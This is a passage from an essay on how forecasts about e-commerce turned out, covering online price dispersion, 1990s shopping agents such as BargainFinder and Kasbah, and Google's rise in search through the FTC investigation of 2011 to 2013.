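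Bailey and Bakos also looked at thirteen firms in electronic markets and asked managers which of a middleman's services became more important online. Security and the exchange of messages did so in all five kinds of market studied, while combining small orders into wholesale ones did so in none. The evidence was thin because it came from projects in an MBA class, the managers were judging their own businesses, and there was no comparison group. But it suggested that a technology that makes one of a middleman's jobs unnecessary can make another more valuable, which the broader forecasts had missed.

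Experts found it easier to predict which services would matter than which companies would provide them. Bailey and Bakos chose Firefly, which recommended products based on the tastes of similar customers, as their example of a successful strategy. Microsoft bought Firefly in 1998 and closed it the next year, but recommendations of that kind later became a standard feature of online shops.

In 2001 Michael Porter, a professor of business strategy at Harvard, disputed many investors' belief that the first company to enter an online market would win it because customers would find it hard to leave and network effects would keep rivals out. Porter argued that customers could usually switch with a click and that strong network effects were rare. He expected the internet to lower profits in most industries by making it easier to compare prices and launch competing businesses, and he thought established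 firms would do best by combining it with their existing strengths. This was a good forecast for most online retailers but a poor one for Amazon, which had been among the first to sell books online and kept its lead.

### What happened to prices

Bakos reports an early study in which Joseph Bailey and Erik Brynjolfsson compared prices for 337 book, CD and software titles at 52 online and conventional retailers and found little evidence that the internet was cheaper. Books and CDs should have been the easiest case for the theory, since a given title is the same wherever a customer buys it.

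Brynjolfsson and Smith (2000), in *Frictionless Commerce?*, then collected more than 8,500 prices for books and CDs from 41 online and conventional outlets over fifteen months. Online prices were 9% to 16% lower, depending on whether they counted taxes, shipping and the cost of going shopping. The model's price in the table above is pure profit, but a real price also covers the shop's costs, so a small percentage cut in a real price can be a large cut in profit. If a shop pays $7 for a book and sells it for $10, a 10% price cut takes a third of its margin.

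The spread of prices fitted the theory much less well. Online prices differed between shops by an average of 33% for books and 25% for CDs, according to INFORMS's *Internet Brand Leaders Dominate Low Price Competitors, MIT Study Shows*, a summary from the study's publisher. Amazon easily led online book sales, although three of the eight online bookshops in the study were cheaper on average. One of them, Books.com, had a lower price than Amazon 99% of the time. In CDs, Amazon overtook the previous leader, CDNOW, within three months of entering the market, while both charged about $1 more than the cheapest shops. Brynjolfsson and Smith suggested that shoppers might know of only one or two online shops, or might trust a familiar name more.

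*Prices and Price Dispersion on the Web* tested whether shoppers simply needed time to learn by tracking the prices of 399 books at 32 online bookshops between August 1999 and January 2000. It found no change in either the prices or their spread. Six months is a short period, but online shopping was growing very fast then.

Life insurance gives the best evidence that easier search itself lowered prices. Term life insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a fixed period, which makes policies easy to compare. Average premiums for one-year renewable policies fell from $3.20 to $2.50 per $1,000 of cover between 1993 and 1997, according to Chicago Booth's *Life Insurance in the Information Age*. Several comparison websites opened in those years, but premiums might have fallen anyway.

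Brown and Goolsbee (2002), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, used records of individual insurance policies to compare groups of customers whose internet use grew at different speeds, allowing for differences in the people and the policies. A 10% rise in the share of a group using the internet cut its average premium by as much as 5%. Prices had not fallen with internet use before the comparison sites opened, and they did not fall for types of insurance that the sites left out. If internet users had been better bargainers, their premiums should have fallen in those cases too.

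Brown and Goolsbee estimated that the internet had reduced term life insurance prices by 8% to 15% and saved consumers $115 million to $215 million a year. That would be between a third and two-thirds of the fall of about 22% in the Chicago Booth figures. The spread of prices within similar groups of customers first widened, then narrowed as more people used the comparison sites. This makes sense if some insurers first offered low prices only where customers were comparing, and the others had to follow later.

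The forecasters were therefore right that prices would fall, but how far they fell varied by product, and the idea that everyone would pay the same low price was wrong for books and CDs. Bakos had seen part of the reason when he wrote that sellers could make their prices hard to compare, as airlines did by offering hundreds of changing fares on a single route. Sellers could also avoid direct comparison by making their products different from one another.

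### Why prices fell while a few sellers grew

In *E-Commerce and the Market Structure of Retail Industries*, Goldmanis, Hortacsu and colleagues (2010) showed why low prices and many small sellers need not go together. Like the friction-free forecasts, they treated online shopping as a fall in search costs, but they let sellers' costs differ. When searching is hard, a high-cost shop survives because its customers don't know about a better one. When searching gets easier, customers move to the low-cost seller.

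A hypothetical example shows how online search can lower the average price customers pay while concentrating the market. Ten shops each have a tenth of the market. Nine charge $15 and one, with lower costs, charges $13, so the average price paid is $14.80. If online search lets the cheaper shop win 60% of the customers, the average falls to $13.80 even though no shop has changed its price.

Goldmanis and colleagues tested the idea with US data on travel agencies, bookshops and new car dealers, and found that market share shifted in the predicted direction in all three. The model is better than the earlier ones at predicting which firms survive, but Amazon's early record in books and CDs does not fit it perfectly, because customers chose a shop they trusted even when it was not the cheapest.

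Bakos had described other forces in 1998. A single online retailer can serve a very large market, spreading the cost of its warehouses and software over more sales. Payment systems and software may also become more useful as more people adopt them. He warned that these economies of scale might lead to "a winner-take-all market structure" with one or a few dominant firms. The warning takes up a few sentences of an article mostly about efficient markets, but it was one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

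Large physical stores, as well as online shopping, contributed to concentration in retailing. Hortaçsu and Syverson found in *The Ongoing Evolution of US Retail* (2015) that warehouse clubs, huge stores that sell in bulk to members, had until then changed the industry more than e-commerce. Amazon added $38 billion of US sales between 2000 and 2013, while the warehouse club Costco added $50 billion, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Blame Costco, not Amazon, for the death of your local Sears*. Sales at warehouse clubs and supercentres (very large general stores) rose from about $50 billion in 1992 to more than $400 billion in 2013, while online and mail-order sales rose from about the same level to roughly $350 billion.

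The paper predicted that physical shops would survive for a long time, and most US retail spending still takes place in them. However, growth at the big stores slowed after 2007 while online sales kept rising, so a comparison ending in 2013 understates the effect of the web. Because shops still account for most spending, Amazon's share of US online sales is several times its share of all US retail sales, and how dominant it appears depends on which market is measured. Microsoft's share of operating systems similarly depended on whether the court counted Apple's.

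### The Long Tail

In 2004 Chris Anderson, the editor of Wired magazine, predicted that sales would shift from a few hits to the "long tail" of niche products. A physical shop stocks only products that sell well enough to pay for their shelf space, while an online shop can list almost everything. Anderson argued that search and recommendation tools would lead people to obscure titles they preferred, which in Bakos's terms would lower the fit cost.

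Brynjolfsson and colleagues found support for this in Amazon's book sales. A substantial part came from titles that a large bookshop would not have stocked, and the researchers estimated that customers gained much more from the wider choice than from lower prices. Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School studied music and video sales and reached a gloomier conclusion in 2008. The tail had grown longer, but most titles in it hardly sold, and a small number of hits had become more important.

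Much of the disagreement comes from how concentration is measured. Suppose a shop stocks 1,000 titles and the best-selling 100 bring in half its sales. It moves online and lists 100,000 titles, and the top 100 now bring in only 40%, so sales look less concentrated. But the top 100 were 10% of the old catalogue, and the top 10% of the new one is 10,000 titles, which might easily bring in 90%. Measured by the share going to the top 10% of titles, sales have become far more concentrated. Anderson needed to state which measure would decide whether his forecast was right.

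The number of shops matters more to a small publisher than the number of titles. A company that lists a million books selling 50 copies a year each can do very well from the Long Tail, even though each writer gains little. Sales may therefore spread over more products while passing through fewer sellers, and a forecast of greater variety does not imply a less concentrated market.

### Travel agents, bookshops and newspapers

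Travel agents lost ground first. US airlines began capping agents' commissions in 1995 and stopped paying standard commissions in 2002. The computer systems that had doubled agents' share of bookings no longer gave them an advantage once the web let travellers search flights themselves. Forecasts of disintermediation were right about high-street agents but only partly right about travel as a whole, because airlines took over some sales through their own sites while others went to new middlemen such as Expedia, which Bakos had already identified in 1998.

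Online bookselling still needed a middleman, because somebody had to deliver the books. Barnes & Noble shrank, the Borders chain closed in 2011, and Amazon became the largest American bookseller. It replaced many other middlemen, and publishers that had hoped to reach readers directly had to deal with a single very powerful shop.

Newspapers had the most warning, since forecasters in the videotex years had predicted their decline, but their worst losses came later than the travel agents'. US newspaper advertising fell steeply from the mid-2000s. Most early forecasts had focused on whether people would read news on a screen, but newspapers were also middlemen between advertisers and readers, and that business suffered at least as much. Classified advertisements were short, standard and easy to search, so they moved online readily, and newspapers lost the money that had paid for reporting.

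This order roughly matches the test that Malone and colleagues proposed in 1986, under which electronic markets suit products that are standard and easy to describe. A plane ticket is both, and it needs no delivery. Cars and houses are harder to standardize and describe. Bakos expected online car sellers to start paying dealers for test drives, because he thought the websites could not go on using showrooms for free, but such payments never became common and dealers still sell most new cars. The last item on Davenport's 1993 list was finding a home. Most American buyers now look at listings online, but most still buy through an agent.

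## Shopping agents of the 1990s and the economy they were expected to create

The economists who wrote about easier search assumed that people would do the searching. From about 1994, computer scientists, journalists and analysts forecast that buyers would hand the searching, and eventually the bargaining, to programs called agents. Jennings and Wooldridge's *Applying Agent Technology* (1995) defined an agent as a self-contained problem solver that works without constant human direction, communicates with people and other agents, responds to changes around it and takes the initiative. A shopping agent finds, compares, negotiates or buys on a person's behalf.

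In a 1995 BusinessWeek article, which Elon University reproduces in part, Amy Cortese described Telescript, a programming language for agents. She suggested that an agent could search the internet for the best deal on a 30-year mortgage and order the application form. In the 1997 paper *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues called the scenarios in Telescript's white paper inspiring but said that, as far as they knew, nobody had built them.

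### Ovum's market forecast

The most quoted forecast came from the British analyst firm Ovum, in its 1994 report *Intelligent agents: the new revolution in software*. According to Jennings and Wooldridge, Ovum expected sales of agent software to grow from $37 million in 1994 to $2.6 billion in 2000. Sales would have had to slightly more than double every year for six years.

Versions of Ovum's forecast differ. Jennings and Wooldridge describe the market as worldwide in their text, but their chart covers only the US and Europe. Separate Ovum figures apparently put the US and European market at $476 million in 1995 and at least $3.9 billion in 2000. The 1995 figure is about twice the $239 million in Jennings and Wooldridge's chart, which labels the year as 1996 in one place and 1995 in another. Ovum's estimates of the market's size at the time were therefore about as uncertain as its forecast.

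Nobody could check the forecast in 2000, because there was no agreed test of what counted as agent software. In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* (1999), Nwana and Ndumu noted that companies with "agent" products mostly made their money from something else, such as a search site that an agent made more attractive. They found it very hard to say what revenue was due to agents, and thought it unclear who was making money from agents or ever would.

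The forecast had little to do with trade. Jennings and Wooldridge's chart divides the market into seven uses, none of which is shopping. Messaging and information retrieval together account for more than half of the total for 2000. Ovum turned to commerce in April 1997 with a 300-page report priced at $2,220. According to a summary on a University of Maryland, Baltimore County, website about agents (UMBC, 1997), Ovum foresaw "new virtual markets, brokered by agents" and warned that buyers' agents could leave price as the only difference between products. Ovum also asked whose agents would control transactions, which proved more useful than the market forecast.

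### How the programs worked

In *Agent-mediated electronic commerce* (1998), Guttman, Moukas and Maes of the MIT Media Lab surveyed the working shopping agents, several of which their lab had built. They divided buying into six stages taken from marketing research and asked where agents could help.

| Stage | What the buyer does | Systems in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Need identification | Notices a need | A few simple alerts, such as Amazon's "Eyes" |
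| Product brokering | Decides what to buy | PersonaLogic, Firefly, Tete-a-Tete |
| Merchant brokering | Decides whom to buy from | BargainFinder, Jango, Kasbah, Tete-a-Tete |
| Negotiation | Settles price and terms | AuctionBot, Kasbah, Tete-a-Tete |
| Purchase and delivery | Pays and receives the goods | None |
| Service and evaluation | Judges the product and the seller | Ratings of traders in Kasbah |

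In 1995, Andersen Consulting developed BargainFinder, the first shopping agent to compare prices online. A user named a music CD, and the program requested its price from nine online shops the way a web browser would. Web pages mixed prices with instructions for displaying the page to people, so Andersen's programmers had to write a "wrapper" for each shop, code that located the price on the page. Whenever a shop redesigned its site, they had to rewrite the wrapper.

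A third of the shops blocked BargainFinder's requests because they did not want to compete on price alone, and the program ignored the reviews and other services on their own pages. About the same number of little-known shops asked Andersen to include them. The comparison covered only nine shops, so each group was probably about three firms. Bakos gives a higher figure, about half, which may refer to the same program. The blocking is what one would expect from his model of easier search.

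Jango got around both problems for a time. It generated wrappers automatically from a site's responses to example queries, which worked on nearly half of the sites it tried. It also sent its requests from the user's own browser, so shops could not tell them from an ordinary customer's. Guttman and colleagues pointed out that this left shops with public catalogues few ways to keep agents out. Excite, a web portal, bought Jango's maker in 1997 and moved the searches to its own servers, where shops could presumably have blocked them again.

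Tete-a-Tete, from the Media Lab, tried to give shops a reason to cooperate by negotiating over delivery, warranties and other terms as well as price. Each shop's agent proposed a complete offer, and the shopper's agent ranked the offers by the shopper's stated preferences and asked for changes. Suppose one shop offers a camera for $100 in seven days and another offers it for $108 tomorrow. If the shopper would pay $2 for each day saved, the agent will count the second offer as $4 better, although BargainFinder would have ranked it lower because of its price.

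### A day of trading at MIT

Kasbah, also from the Media Lab, was a marketplace of agents that bargained with one another. A seller gave an agent an asking price, a lowest acceptable price, a deadline and one of three strategies. An "anxious" agent lowered its price steadily, a "greedy" one held out until near the deadline, and a "cool-headed" one fell in between. Buyers' agents raised their offers in the same ways, except that the patient strategy was called "frugal". A formula that fits the description in Chavez and colleagues is

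asking price = D − (D − L) × (t/T)^k

D is the desired price, L the lowest acceptable price, t the time elapsed and T the time allowed. The exponent k is 1 for an anxious agent, 2 for a cool-headed one and 3 for a greedy one.

Suppose a seller starts at 60 and will accept as little as 30, while a buyer starts at 20 and will pay up to 50. Both create their agents at 11 a.m. with a deadline of 5 p.m. The agents make a deal when the two prices meet.

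| Seller | Buyer | Time of deal | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | Anxious | 3:00 p.m. | 40 |
| Anxious | Frugal | 3:51 p.m. | 36 |
| Greedy | Frugal | 4:14 p.m. | 40 |

A patient agent gets a better price from an impatient opponent. Two patient agents settle on the same price as two impatient ones, but more than an hour later.

The Media Lab tested Kasbah on 30 October 1996 with about 200 people, 171 of them guests from industry at a symposium. Each guest received three objects and 50 "bits" of play money, and a bottle of wine cost 70 bits at the end of the day. The guests used 20 kiosks to create agents that traded nine kinds of goods, including mugs, watches and cameras, and a pager alerted them when an agent had made a deal. In six hours they created 625 agents, of which 510 made deals. Each trade involved a buying agent and a selling agent, so there were probably about 255 trades.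 The 82% success rate is also inflated, because the organisers' transaction centre stood in for people who did not turn up and added its own agents just before closing to distribute the remaining goods.

Some results matched the design. Anxious agents paid about 45 bits on average for a mug and frugal ones about 25, and 90% of the anxious agents got one, against 65% of the frugal. But for most other goods, the frugal agents made deals more often. One likely reason is that people changed or deleted their agents 6.5 times on average. Some skipped symposium sessions to watch them. Very few people chose the frugal strategy, so its results come from a small sample.

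The guests also caused trouble that the agents could not detect. Somebody spread a false rumour that everyone would receive a free watch, people rushed to lower their watch-buying agents' offers, and the price collapsed until the organisers denied the rumour. Some guests spent more than they had, because nothing stopped several agents from promising the same money. Others bypassed the agents and traded face to face. The trial showed that people with no training could use trading agents and enjoy it, but not whether they would trust an agent with their own money, because the money in the trial could only be exchanged for wine.

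### Forecasts of an agent economy

Guttman and colleagues predicted that the largest changes would come once all programs shared standards for defining goods, services and payments. Agents would then form groups to bid on a contract and dissolve them afterwards, and markets would "approach perfect efficiency". In an efficient market, every worthwhile trade takes place and goods go to the people who value them most. The forecast took the 1980s theory of cheaper coordination to its limit, where finding and supervising a supplier would cost almost nothing. But it gave no date or measure of efficiency, so nobody can say how far it has come true. It also assumed that sellers would take part, although the same survey reported that a third of BargainFinder's shops had refused.

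Chavez and colleagues were more careful. They wrote that one could argue agent markets would make the economy more efficient, and they left open what would happen to brokers once agents did the work of matching buyers with sellers.

Hermans made the boldest forecasts with specific dates in *Intelligent Software Agents on the Internet*. He expected that software as good as a research librarian at finding content would be available in 1998, and that agents would generate more internet traffic than people by about 2000. In 1999 Nwana and Ndumu found almost no system that could carry out requests such as compiling a report on six competitors' financial results. The traffic forecast is harder to judge because Hermans did not say whether agents included the programs that search engines already used to find new web pages.

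Hermans also thought that agents able to understand any request in ordinary language would probably not appear until 2000. Chatbots that could follow most such requests reached the public in late 2022, about 22 years later than he expected. He was right that people would adopt agents slowly, and only where they were more convenient than what people already used.

### Why progress stalled

Nwana and Ndumu called their assessment of five years' progress "rather gloomy". They had built agent software themselves at British Telecom's research laboratories and had no commercial reason to disparage their own field. Their review was a statement of opinion, and they said many colleagues would disagree with it.

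Their main example was a personal travel agent, a program that would arrange a trip from a town near London to the east coast of the United States. The program would first have to find airlines, hotels and taxi firms that offered what the traveller needed. In 1999 it could do so only through a directory that somebody updated by hand, and such a directory could not keep up with an open network where services appeared and vanished every day.

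The agent and the airline's system must then use the same words in the same sense. Researchers had designed languages for agents to ask or tell each other things, but these did not define the words in the messages. "First leg", for example, has a different meaning in a travel booking than it does elsewhere. Computer scientists call an agreed set of terms and their relations an ontology. Nwana and Ndumu thought the lack of shared ontologies was perhaps the main obstacle to agents working together, and they doubted that even the car industry could agree on one for its own products.

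The airline's database was also built before anyone thought of agents, so a programmer had to rewrite it or add a translation layer. This work had to be repeated for millions of old systems, and few researchers were trying to automate it.

Researchers had largely solved the problem of planning a trip so that the taxi meets the train, because they could borrow methods from older work in artificial intelligence. Nwana and Ndumu accused their colleagues of publishing on such problems because they were interesting and leaving the tedious ones alone. This helps explain why the forecasts were too optimistic. Demonstrations showed what researchers had solved, and the same team usually wrote all the agents in a demonstration, so the agents shared a vocabulary from the start.

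Trust was another obstacle. Nwana and Ndumu wrote that people would have to trust an agent before giving it the personal information it needed, and they found almost no studies of what users thought of such programs. One exception was the Media Lab's early testing of Kasbah, in which people felt uneasy about handing a purchase to an agent whose behaviour was hard to predict. They preferred simple agents with fixed strategies to "smarter" ones that adapted to the market. Chavez and colleagues concluded that trust would limit the sophistication of trading agents more than AI technology would, which was a broad conclusion to draw from a few tests of very limited agents.

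### The Semantic Web

Guttman and colleagues hoped shopping agents would benefit from XML, a format that lets a website label a number as a price instead of only specifying where to display it. They added that the labels would help only if every shop gave them the same meanings, and that nobody knew who should define them.

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, proposed an answer called the Semantic Web with James Hendler and Ora Lassila in Scientific American in May 2001. Sites would publish facts as three-part statements, such as "this book – has price – $10", and identify each part by a web address, so that two shops could point to the same definition of "price". Where sites used different terms, published ontologies would let software translate between them. In the article's opening story, a brother and sister need to arrange physical therapy for their mother. An agent gets the prescription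 from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated clinics nearby that her insurance covers, and fits the appointments around the family's schedules.

In 2006 Berners-Lee and two other colleagues wrote that the idea remained largely unrealized. The proposal had covered vocabulary but not incentives. Labelling a site took work and brought its owner no benefit until agents could read the labels, and agents were not worth building until many sites had labels. A shop that had blocked BargainFinder had even less reason to add them. Labels for products and prices spread widely only after 2011, when Google, Microsoft and Yahoo backed a common vocabulary called Schema.org and labelled sites could hope for better-looking search results.

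### What survived

Price comparison outlasted BargainFinder. In January 1999, Los Angeles Times (1999) recommended "shopping bots" to ordinary readers, giving the example of MySimon, which found a Pokémon game at 11 shops besides Toys R Us. CNET, a technology news site, bought MySimon for $700 million in 2000. Consumer Futures, a British consumer body, reported in 2014 that 56% of UK consumers had used a comparison site in the previous two years.

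In December 1998 the Wall Street Journal described shopping bots as "a consumer's dream — and a merchant's nightmare", and in a few markets this was nearly true. *The Impact of Shopbots on Electronic Markets* (Smith, 2002) describes a study of Pricewatch, a comparison site for computer parts, where a shop that raised the price of the cheapest memory chips by 1% could lose roughly half its sales. Shops responded by advertising a poor-quality chip at a very low price, then steering visitors to a more expensive one.

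The comparison sites partly shifted from serving buyers to serving sellers. At first they listed offers by price and earned money from advertisements and commissions of 3% to 5%. In late 2000 and early 2001 most of them began selling the top places in their lists to shops, which brought in about 40% of a typical site's revenue. MySimon's chief executive had already said that a bot that compared only prices and seemed intended to destroy retailers' brands was "hardly a recipe for success". Ovum had asked whose agents would control transactions, and in 2001 buyers were using agents for free while sellers paid for them.

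Recommendations survived because they did not need a shared vocabulary. Firefly, which Maes had co-founded, relied only on who had liked a product and needed no information about what the product was.

Of the tools that survived, automatic bidding was the most similar to Kasbah. An eBay buyer enters the most they will pay, and the site raises their bid only as far as needed to stay ahead of rivals. If the buyer's limit is $50 and the next bidder stops at $30, the buyer pays slightly more than $30. The program has one fixed strategy that anyone can understand, as Kasbah's users had preferred. It also doesn't have to search for sellers or translate their terms, because every auction takes place on eBay under the same rules. Chavez and colleagues had hoped that trading agents would encourage people to buy and sell more second-hand goods. eBay brought about much of that trade, but people still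 wrote the listings and chose what to buy.

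## Search engines, 1998 to 2013: a market few expected to matter or to concentrate

The shopping agents of the 1990s compared a handful of shops at a time. General search engines, which index the whole web, became a far larger business, but in the late 1990s most companies that ran them treated search as one feature among many. Yahoo, Excite and Lycos were becoming portals, home pages that combined search with news, email and shopping and sold advertising on all of it. AOL offered its subscribers a similar mix. A portal earned more the longer people stayed, but a good search engine quickly sends them to other sites. According to the Internet History Podcast, Wall Street favoured the portal model.

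### Excite turns down Google

Excite, then second to Yahoo, had a chance to buy Google cheaply, and people involved still disagree about why it refused. *Excite passed up buying Google for $750,000 in 1999* (Weintraub, 2010) gives the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla's recollection that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, asked for $1 million and he talked them down to $750,000. Excite's chief executive, George Bell, said on a podcast that the price also included about 1% of Excite. That stake would have been worth about $72 million at the $7.2 billion that @Home, an internet access company, paid for Excite in 1999, according to Business Insider.

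Bell said Excite spent several weeks comparing its engine with Google's on hundreds of fairly common searches and saw little difference. He said he refused because Page insisted that Excite replace its own search technology with Google's, which Bell thought his hundreds of engineers would not accept. The journalist Steven Levy gives another account, which Bell calls "baloney", in *In the Plex*. Levy writes that a search for "Internet" brought up Chinese pages on Excite and useful guides to browsers on Google, and that Bell was upset because people who found what they wanted would leave the site.

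If Levy is right, the portal model led directly to Excite's refusal. Bell's account makes Excite look better, but the test he describes was a poor one. Search engines differ least on common searches, which have many good pages to choose from. They differ more on rare ones, and the web was growing quickly. Bell recalled that Excite's technical founder thought Google's methods would let it grow fast, which a side-by-side comparison of results could not show.

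Google's founders also had modest expectations. By Levy's account, Page estimated that his technology would raise Excite's revenue by about $130,000 a day. He wanted $1.6 million to install it, roughly twelve days of that added revenue, and then to go back to his doctorate.

A single refused deal that became famous only in hindsight cannot show what most people believed. Excite's price is better evidence, because investors put $7.2 billion into the portal and it was bankrupt by 2001. According to the economics website Econlib (2004), few people in 1999 expected Yahoo to lose its place as the top search engine.

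### The business the portals missed

Portals charged advertisers for showing a banner to everyone who opened a page. In 1998 a company called GoTo.com, later renamed Overture, began auctioning places in its search results, and advertisers paid only when somebody clicked. Lawyers at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, later explained in a staff memo that search ads appeal to advertisers because a search shows what the visitor wants at that moment, whereas a banner advertiser knows only which page the visitor is looking at (FTC, 2012).

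Google adopted pay-per-click auctions in 2002 and changed the ranking rule. Overture put the highest bidder first. Google also considered how likely people were to click:

score = bid per click × expected click rate

Suppose one advertiser bids $1.00 and 2% of people click on its advert, while another bids $0.60 and 5% click. Multiplying each bid by its click rate gives scores of 2 cents and 3 cents, so the lower bidder comes first. In a simplified version of the auction, it pays just enough to keep that place, which is $0.40 a click, and Google earns 2 cents each time it shows the advert. If the highest bidder came first under the same payment rule, it would pay $0.60 a click and Google would earn only 1.2 cents. Google therefore made more money by showing adverts that people found useful.

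Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $1.46 billion in 2003, according to eWeek's *A Google Cheat Sheet*. By the time of the FTC's memo, it was nearly $38 billion a year, 96% of it from advertising.

Search also improved with use. Google's former head of search quality, Udi Manber, testified that if 80% of people clicked on the second result and only 10% on the first, Google would eventually swap them. More searches let the company run more experiments at once. More users attracted more advertisers, whose bids raised the price of a click, and Google could spend the money on better search and on deals that brought in more users. Google called this a "virtuous cycle" in its own documents.

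Witnesses disagreed about how strong the cycle was. Brin testified that, as a rough rule, doubling the number of searches might improve quality by 1%. Google had about five times as many searches as Bing, Microsoft's search engine, so by Brin's rule its results would be about 2.3% better. But in 2009, before the FTC began investigating, Manber had written that Microsoft's quality would improve "significantly" with Google's traffic, and that Google's would drop significantly with Microsoft's. Brin had a reason to play down the effect, because the FTC suspected Google of keeping searches from rivals. Microsoft, which had the opposite interest, had forecast that extra searches from an alliance with Yahoo would raise Bing's revenue per search by 20%, but the FTC's lawyers found a smaller gain.

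Even a small advantage in quality could matter a great deal, because search is free and a slightly worse search engine cannot attract users by cutting its prices, as a shop can.

### The doubts of 2004

By the time Google sold shares to the public on 19 August 2004, analysts accepted that search made money but doubted that Google could keep its lead. In June, CNN/Money (2004) had described the rise of search from "an Internet afterthought" to a model that every online advertising company had adopted. An analyst named Kessler told CNN/Money that search services would become increasingly similar. An eWeek writer objected that Google was "still just a search engine", and an article on the Mendoza School of Business website reported that many investors preferred Yahoo, which had more varied revenue and much cheaper shares.

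Several sceptics of Google's IPO made forecasts about its share price. Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, thought early buyers would probably lose money, according to nikcub.me's *The Google IPO Skeptics*. La Monica (2004) advised readers of CNN/Money to wait, since the shares might be a better bargain in a few months. Google sold the shares at $85, the low end of expectations according to Fortune (2015). They opened at $100 and ended the year above $190.

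In InternetNews' *Google's IPO Jumps to $100 at Open*, Chris Winfield, who ran a search marketing firm, said Google faced too much competition from Microsoft and Yahoo to keep its share of the search market. Raffi Amit, a management professor, asked in Knowledge at Wharton whether Microsoft could build a search engine into Internet Explorer and do to Google what it had done to Netscape. Other Wharton professors also saw strong competitors but disagreed about how serious the threat was.

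Yahoo's fall from first place and Netscape's defeat made these doubts reasonable. But Yahoo had led the market before advertising auctions began to fund the cycle that now favoured the leader.

### Microsoft, specialised sites and social networks

In June 2004 Google supplied the results for 41.6% of searches by North American users and Yahoo for 31.5%, according to Nielsen NetRatings figures in Search Engine Journal. The article expected Microsoft's forthcoming search engine to have a "major impact" but gave no number. By 2012 Google had 66.7% of US searches, Yahoo 15% and Bing 14%, according to the research company comScore. The 2004 figure included sites that bought Google's results, and adding two such sites, Ask and AOL, brings the 2012 figure to about 71%. The two companies measured searches differently, but the increase is too large for that to explain it. Any forecast that Google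 would lose share did worse than a forecast of no change.

Microsoft tried to compete with Google in search. It spent more than $4.5 billion in 2010 on Bing's algorithms and computing capacity, and was losing about $2 billion a year. It did not do to Google what it had done to Netscape, partly because of the antitrust case that had followed. Gene Burrus, then a lawyer at Microsoft, has said that the company held back from using its browser to keep people away from Google because it feared another such case. Forecasters who used Netscape as a precedent did not allow for this caution.

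Google's managers were more worried about specialised sites. "Rise of the Aggregators", a 2008 presentation, warned that British users were going straight to MoneySupermarket, a price-comparison site. In a 2010 document, Google's staff feared that the company would be left with the searches that were not profitable enough for specialised rivals to serve.

Google responded by putting its own shopping and local results on its main page and pushing down most rival comparison sites. Between July 2007 and July 2008, its product search rose from seventh to first among such sites in page views. As with Netscape, the forecast prompted a response that helped keep it from coming true.

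Not all specialised sites suffered. Manne and Auer (2021), in *The FTC Did Not ‘Fumble the Future’ in Its Google Search Investigation*, point to the growth of Airbnb, Booking.com and Zillow. Market-share data don't show how much business Google lost to such sites, because they count only general searches and leave out, for example, a search for shoes on Amazon.

Facebook was a threat to Google because people might ask their friends for advice instead of a search engine. Google launched a social network, Google Plus, in 2011 and closed it to consumers in 2019. The idea that social networks would overtake Google was much closer to the truth about advertising, where Facebook became one of Google's largest competitors, than about search, where Google's share went on rising.

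### The FTC's staff papers

The FTC began investigating Google in June 2011 and closed the main part of the case in January 2013. On 8 August 2012 its lawyers and its economists sent the commissioners separate memos. The Wall Street Journal published every other page of the lawyers' memo in 2015, and Politico published 312 pages of internal papers in March 2021. The papers are useful as forecasts because the lawyers and economists had seen the companies' private documents and interviewed their executives, though both groups were also trying to win an argument.

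The lawyers wanted to sue Google for copying reviews and other content from sites such as Yelp, restricting tools that would have let advertisers manage campaigns on several search engines at once, and signing restrictive contracts with websites that used its search adverts. They advised against suing over the way Google favoured its own results, though they called that decision "a close call". A supplementary memo urged action on contracts that made Google the default search engine on 86% of smartphones. The economists, Christopher Adams and John Yun, recommended closing the case.

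| Expectation in 2012 | Held by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile search, at 8% of searches, was too small to matter much | Economists | About 62% of searches by 2021 |
| Mobile search would soon overtake desktop search | Lawyers, citing Google's and Microsoft's documents | Google announced this for the US in May 2015 |
| Microsoft and Yahoo would remain strong rivals, with a steady 30% of searches | Economists | All Google's rivals together had about 11% in 2020 |
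| Rival phone systems would keep competing | Economists | Nearly all US smartphones used Android or Apple's iOS by 2021 |
| Newer kinds of advert, apart from those on social media, had "limited potential for growth" | Lawyers | Adverts that track people across the web became a large business |

The economists' worst mistake was about mobile search. They wrote that its share was "changing rapidly" but gave that little weight, in effect forecasting no change. The lawyers had Google documents showing that mobile had grown from 9.5% of Google's searches in 2010 to 17.3% in 2011. Another year of growth at that rate would have taken it to about 31%.

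They also chose a measure that made switching look common. About 80% of people used a search engine other than Google in a given month, and Microsoft and Yahoo together had as many monthly users as Google. By that measure, someone who searches Google 1,000 times and Bing once counts equally as a user of both. Advertisers pay for clicks, so the number of searches matters far more to them than the number of users.

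The economists estimated that Google supplied only 10% of the traffic to shopping comparison sites and 17.5% of the traffic to local business sites, and concluded that it could not hurt them much. The lawyers, using Yelp's data, found that 92% of visits to review sites came from Google. Manne and Auer object that Yelp was a complainant and that its figure left out its phone app, which accounted for 40% of its searches. That criticism is fair, but the economists' conclusion also has a weakness, because it treats a site's audience as fixed. Suppose a site loses 20% of its regular users every year and finds 80% of their replacements through Google. If Google halves the number of new users it sends, the site's audience will eventually shrink by 40%, even if its regular users rarely go through Google.

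The forecast about targeted adverts comes from the lawyers' memo, but Politico's article has led people to blame the economists. It reported that the economists had won the argument against suing, then listed the forecast among the mistakes of the agency's "staff experts". The lawyers were arguing that search adverts were a separate market, which Google dominated, and this was easier to argue if other adverts had little future. The economists had a similar reason to expect strong rivals, and both groups' forecasts were most wrong where an error helped their case.

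Manne and Auer conclude that mistakes on both sides show how unpredictable the market was, and that uncertainty should count against intervention. Ken Heyer, a senior FTC economist, wrote at the time that predicting was difficult but that "ignoring the potential problem is not an option". He opposed a lawsuit mainly because he saw no remedy that would work without costing too much. Later European orders against Google changed little, so his doubts about remedies have held up better than his colleagues' forecasts. But leaving Google alone also depended on a forecast that rivals would still exist if the FTC changed its mind.

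Defenders of the FTC's decision have good evidence on one part of the case. Commissioners Ramirez, Brill and Ohlhausen said that closing the search inquiry was in line with the advice of the agency's lawyers and economists. Salinger and Levinson argue in *Economics and the FTC's Google Investigation* that mixing Google's own results into the page improved the product. The lawyers largely agreed, but their disagreement with the economists over phone contracts turned out to matter more.

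### One click away

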